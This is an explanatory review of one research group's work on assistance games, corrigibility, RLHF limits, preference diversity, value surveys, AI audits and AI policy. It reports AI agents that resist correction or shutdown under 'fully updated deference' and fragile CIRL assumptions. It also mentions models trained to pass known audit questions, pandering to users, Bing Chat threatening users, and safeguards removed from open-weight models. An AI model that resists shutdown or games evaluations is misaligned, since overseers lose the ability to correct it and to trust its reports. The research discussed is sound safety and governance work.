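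*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents a related argument, "fully updated deference", as MIRI's reply to Russell's centre, CHAI. An agent in an assistance game defers because it expects to learn something. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it gains no new information from a shutdown order, so it acts on its best estimate. This is harmless if the estimate is right. In the blog's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. An AI's uncertainty helps only if it includes the thing people want to correct.

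*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that even minor changes to the assumptions that the game happens once, the human is rational and her feedback is free can produce agents that resist correction. In the worked example, waiting is worth 6.8 if H errs 10% of the time, so R will act without asking when asking reduces that value by more than 2.8. The paper also points to nearly corrigible behaviour that may still prevent the worst outcomes. This seems plausible, since R has more reason to ask when the possible harm is larger.

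An agent can also be designed to defer without being unsure of its goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the off switch accessible both rank above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that this makes the agent corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game, even when it can't observe everything.

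In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that designing current systems as solutions to these games would not on its own meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the inference methods of the time couldn't track uncertainty about goals well enough in a system capable of posing such a threat. He did expect nearer-term benefits, such as recommendation systems with richer goals and software that allows continuing oversight.

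That is a substantial concession to the critics about what assistance games can do in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Carey's objection, because better inference wouldn't help an agent whose prior excludes the true goal.

### Goals in ordinary language

One response is to stop fixing the list of possible goals in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends CIRL by replacing the fixed θ with a set of goals, each written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. For example, someone shopping for cake ingredients might decide on a vanilla cake and only later mention that it can't contain dairy. Utility is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

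Exact inference is intractable here, so the team built an approximate method called GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue). As the conversation goes on, a language model proposes sets of goals that fit it and discards unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares pairs of these sets and judges which is more likely, which gives each set an estimated win rate. The agent acts on sets with a win rate of at least 85% and little variance, and it can ask about the others.

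In a revised version, retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, the team tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. A language model simulated the users from written profiles, and other language models graded the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The evidence is fairly weak because the team tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each alternative. In a small check, human raters largely agreed with the automated judge, with correlations of 0.99 for a subset of the shopping tasks and 0.85 for a subset of the robot tasks.

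A separate, more informative test used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidate goals, pairwise comparison found it every time, while simpler prompting methods found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the accuracy of pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The model could recognise the right goal but often failed to generate it, so the missing-feature problem remains in a different form.

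GOOD also learns only from what people say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses GOOD as a baseline for a method that learns from people's actions too, as CIRL did.

### Solving a much larger game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) kept the set of possible goals fixed but made it much larger. The Berkeley team included Hadfield-Menell's former supervisors, Russell and Dragan. In the paper's game, a person builds a house in Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. A correct change to a block earns a point, and an incorrect one loses a point.

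An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to build were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and the search uses those predictions to plan.

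The team tested the assistant with a simulated human on houses it hadn't seen in training. The assistant built about 27% of each house, and the human's building actions fell from 200 to 158. The share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

The model of the human mattered a lot, as the critics of assistance games would expect. Models that treated people as near-optimal planners predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The team's preferred model combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. With this model as the builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert helper much as developers fine-tune language models on human-written answers, cut them only to 241.

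Sixteen real people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-based assistant, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-based assistant's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

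These results make Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doubts about inference look less serious, at least in a world where every goal is an arrangement of ten block types and the list of possible goals always includes the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The method's success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

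## What did the group do once language models arrived?

According to its own publication list, the Algorithmic Alignment Group began publishing papers mainly about language models in 2023. The seven papers listed for 2022 are mainly about image classifiers, reinforcement learning agents, recommendation systems, interpretability, contracts between agents, and law. The table sorts everything on the list by main subject, although a few papers could go in more than one column.

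| Year | Papers | Language models | Audits, law and policy | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In 2023 the group was still publishing on game theory, recommendation systems, and how well image generators imitate particular artists. By 2025 every listed paper was about language models or the oversight of AI.

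The list leaves out several of Hadfield-Menell's papers, though, that appear in the computer science bibliography dblp. They include *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), which Theodore Sumers led, and a 2024 conference paper on hidden context in RLHF, which Anand Siththaranjan led. So Hadfield-Menell was already working on language as a way to convey goals before language models appeared on the group's list. As of July 2026, the list had no entries for that year.

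*Get It in Writing*, a 2022 paper on contracts that Phillip Christoffersen and Andreas Haupt led jointly and wrote with Hadfield-Menell, belongs to the earlier period. It lets selfish learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if anyone who defects must transfer enough reward to the other player, cooperation becomes each player's best choice. The paper proves that if a single agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every stable outcome of a fully observed game gives the highest possible total reward, although the proposer keeps all of the gain.

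### The limits of learning from comparisons

In 2023 RLHF was the main way to fine-tune models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but researchers had published little systematic work on its flaws. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies led a survey with 30 co-authors to fill that gap. The survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), describes 23 problems and sorts them by the stage of training at which they arise. It calls a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would require something other than RLHF.

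| Stage | Problems | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10 | 4 | People can't judge difficult tasks well |
| Reward model | 5 | 4 | One reward function can't represent a diverse society |
| Policy | 6 | 2 | A policy trained on correct rewards can still fail in new settings |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | None |

The reward model has the highest share of fundamental problems. This fits the dissertation's theory, since the reward model is the proxy objective. The survey cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's overoptimisation theorem as a reason to expect problems with the reward model.

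Some problems with feedback would remain even if every rater were honest and careful. In an earlier experiment that the survey describes, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Comparisons also don't show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose answer A is always worth 1 to a rater. Answer B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it at zero. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B's average score is 4.

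Comparisons also do not record why a person preferred an answer. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), led by Dongyoon Hahm of the Korean university KAIST, showed that training can therefore amplify a bias that happens to accompany high-quality answers.

The line between tractable and fundamental problems was a judgement, and Casper and colleagues described it as soft. Their examples come from models that developers have long since replaced, but in 2026 Hahm and colleagues still called RLHF the standard way to align language models. Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways. They also asked companies to disclose how they choose raters, how they treat disagreement among them, and how they test the reward model.

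### How an 80% majority becomes a million to one

The survey classed mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to give much the same answer every time, as a tractable problem. Stewart Slocum later led an attempt to fix it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traced the loss of variety to the KL penalty, a standard part of RLHF.

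KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. During RLHF, developers maximise the average reward minus b times the divergence between the model in training and the model they started with. Without this penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The weight b is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B.

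1. The reward model converts this split into a difference in reward. If a share p of people prefers A, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which here is ln 4.
2. Under the best policy, the odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / b).
3. If the starting odds are even and b is 0.1, the new odds are exp(10 ln 4) = 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1.

The reward model records the disagreement correctly, but the disagreement disappears when the policy is optimised against that model. People who prefer B will almost never see that answer. The same happens when the difference is trivial, such as a mild preference for one of two synonyms.

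Raising b would make the odds less extreme, but it would also keep the model closer to the starting model. The penalty has both effects because KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers to which the starting model assigned low probability. Subtracting b times the divergence therefore rewards variety and penalizes departures from the starting model, both with weight b.

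Slocum's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a weight of its own, α. If π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, r the reward and H the entropy or cross-entropy, the method maximises

E[r] + α·H(π) − b·H(π, π₀).

The odds of A over B become (starting odds)^(b/α) × exp(reward difference / α). Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which α equals b. With even starting odds and an 80/20 split, α has the following effect:

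| α | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 |

At α = 1 the model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it. The advantage over raising b alone is clearest when the starting model favours the minority's answer, B. If it favours B by 10 to 1, ordinary RLHF with b = 1 gives A odds of only 0.4 to 1, so B remains more common. With α = 1 and b = 0.1, the odds are about 3.2 to 1 in favour of A, close to the actual split.

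Developers can already get more variety by raising a model's temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). But in a long answer, a few improbable tokens are enough to produce gibberish. Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers, while keeping their ranking from most to least likely.

The team tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral models with seven billion parameters. They mainly compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. The team paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and on six of them it beat every sampling method tested.

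It also helped with the hardest problems in a set of grade-school math questions. It outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, as one would expect, because variety helps only when the most likely approach is wrong. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy than it had been before training, while higher values of α made it a better guide.

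Quality fell when α was high, so matching the population exactly wasn't the best setting in practice. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset, and much of this was probably random error, which a bias towards the majority helps to remove. The method can't distinguish such errors from real differences in values, so whoever sets α has to guess which they are dealing with.

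Soft Preference Learning also suits questions of taste or politics better than questions of fact, which shouldn't get proportional answers. The RLHF survey had pointed out that a model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

### Measuring whose values a model expresses

Researchers often test whether a finished model represents a range of people by giving it surveys written for humans and comparing its answers with those from different countries. *Randomness, Not Representation*, led jointly by Ariba Khan and Stephen Casper, tested three assumptions behind this approach on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

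They first tested whether a model's answers are stable. They took 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the model's answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a change in format could make a model seem to match a different country.

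In a less direct test, the models rated 600 pairs of job application cover letters, with each pair rewritten to express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six dimensions. So did telling the model to act as a careers adviser or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. But ratings on "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power, changed significantly only when the researchers altered the number of points on the rating scale.

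The team next tested the assumption that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions and then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only a few dimensions, the results were close to chance. But real human data had the same problem, so this finding is evidence against short surveys in general and only weak evidence about language models in particular.

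The models were also hard to steer. When a prompt from earlier research told them to answer as people from a given country would, the average gap between their answers and human answers was 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94, which still made people from another country a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating that country. The improvement suggests that some of the original gap came from poor prompting.

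Khan and colleagues then re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, the model chose the midpoint in every comparison.

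This shows that the ranking depended heavily on the form of the question. It doesn't show whether the model is impartial, because a model may have learned to choose a neutral answer whenever one is available and still treat people unequally in other tasks. To make cultural testing more reliable, Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance, as social scientists often do, and have others try to overturn the results.

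### What should an auditor be able to see?

If small changes in wording can alter a test's result, an outsider who can only ask a model questions is in a weak position. This was one of the arguments in a 2024 paper that Casper and Carson Ezell led jointly. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could do little more than send queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called this black-box access and compared it with two other kinds:

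- White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity, and train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

Querying a model can reveal failures, but no practical number of queries can rule them out. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internals as well. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If its internal representations did not distinguish the two groups, that would be better evidence against such pandering than any number of sample conversations. The authors acknowledged that the tools for this kind of inspection were imperfect.

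Outside-the-box access helps auditors find the causes of a model's problems. For instance, records of who rated a model's answers might explain a social bias. Auditors can also see from a developer's own test results which areas it has already covered.

To reduce the risk of auditors leaking valuable or dangerous technology, Casper and Ezell's team proposed software that lets auditors run analyses without copying the model, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They noted that nuclear inspectors already work on site, and that a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may pose a greater risk than auditors. They admitted that nobody had worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure.

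*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that queries show how a system would behave in practice, work on any type of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, and differ mostly on when the extra evidence from deeper access is worth the extra risk, which depends on how much harm the system could do.

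The audits paper predicted that both the draft EU AI Act and a US executive order would rely on audits. The EU passed its Act in March 2024, but Donald Trump overturned the order in January 2025. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined seven jurisdictions and found that, by February 2025, the EU, China and South Korea had partial requirements for independent risk assessments and none of the seven had a full requirement.

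Public information about safety was also scarce for AI agents, here meaning products that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Casper and Noam Kolt jointly led *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which records 33 pieces of information about each of 67 systems available by the end of 2024. The team asked the developers for corrections, and about 36% replied.

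| Information available to the public | Systems (of 67) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| A safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| External safety evaluations | 6 | 9.0% |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 | 7.5% |

Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, so the figures measure disclosure and can't show how safe the products were. They still show how little a customer or regulator could check. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used products in more depth, so a change in the percentages between editions wouldn't by itself show that developers became more or less open.

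### Should regulation wait for evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Casper led, is a response to people who want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The case for waiting is serious, because a rule based on a mistaken forecast can impose real burdens and be hard to undo.

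Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many researchers have received money from the technology industry. An unprecedented disaster also provides no evidence before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

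The paper's main proposal relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

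They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, reports on incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and another five in part. The UK and Canada each had only one, a government AI institute. No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

They answer the objection that this would burden companies by saying that large developers have already promised to do much of it voluntarily. This answer is weaker for smaller firms, although most of the measures apply only to developers of the most advanced systems. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

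The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group had also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, but didn't say what part regulators should play. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether governments should make these things compulsory now. Bommasani later co-wrote a paper with Casper and Hadfield-Menell on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

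*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. Open weights let every researcher inspect a model's internals, as the audits paper recommended for auditors. They also let users remove safeguards, and the audits paper had already cited evidence that a little further training could undo most of a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues found little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. They argue that developers also need to be open about their methods and evaluations, since a model's weights don't reveal how its developer trained or tested it.
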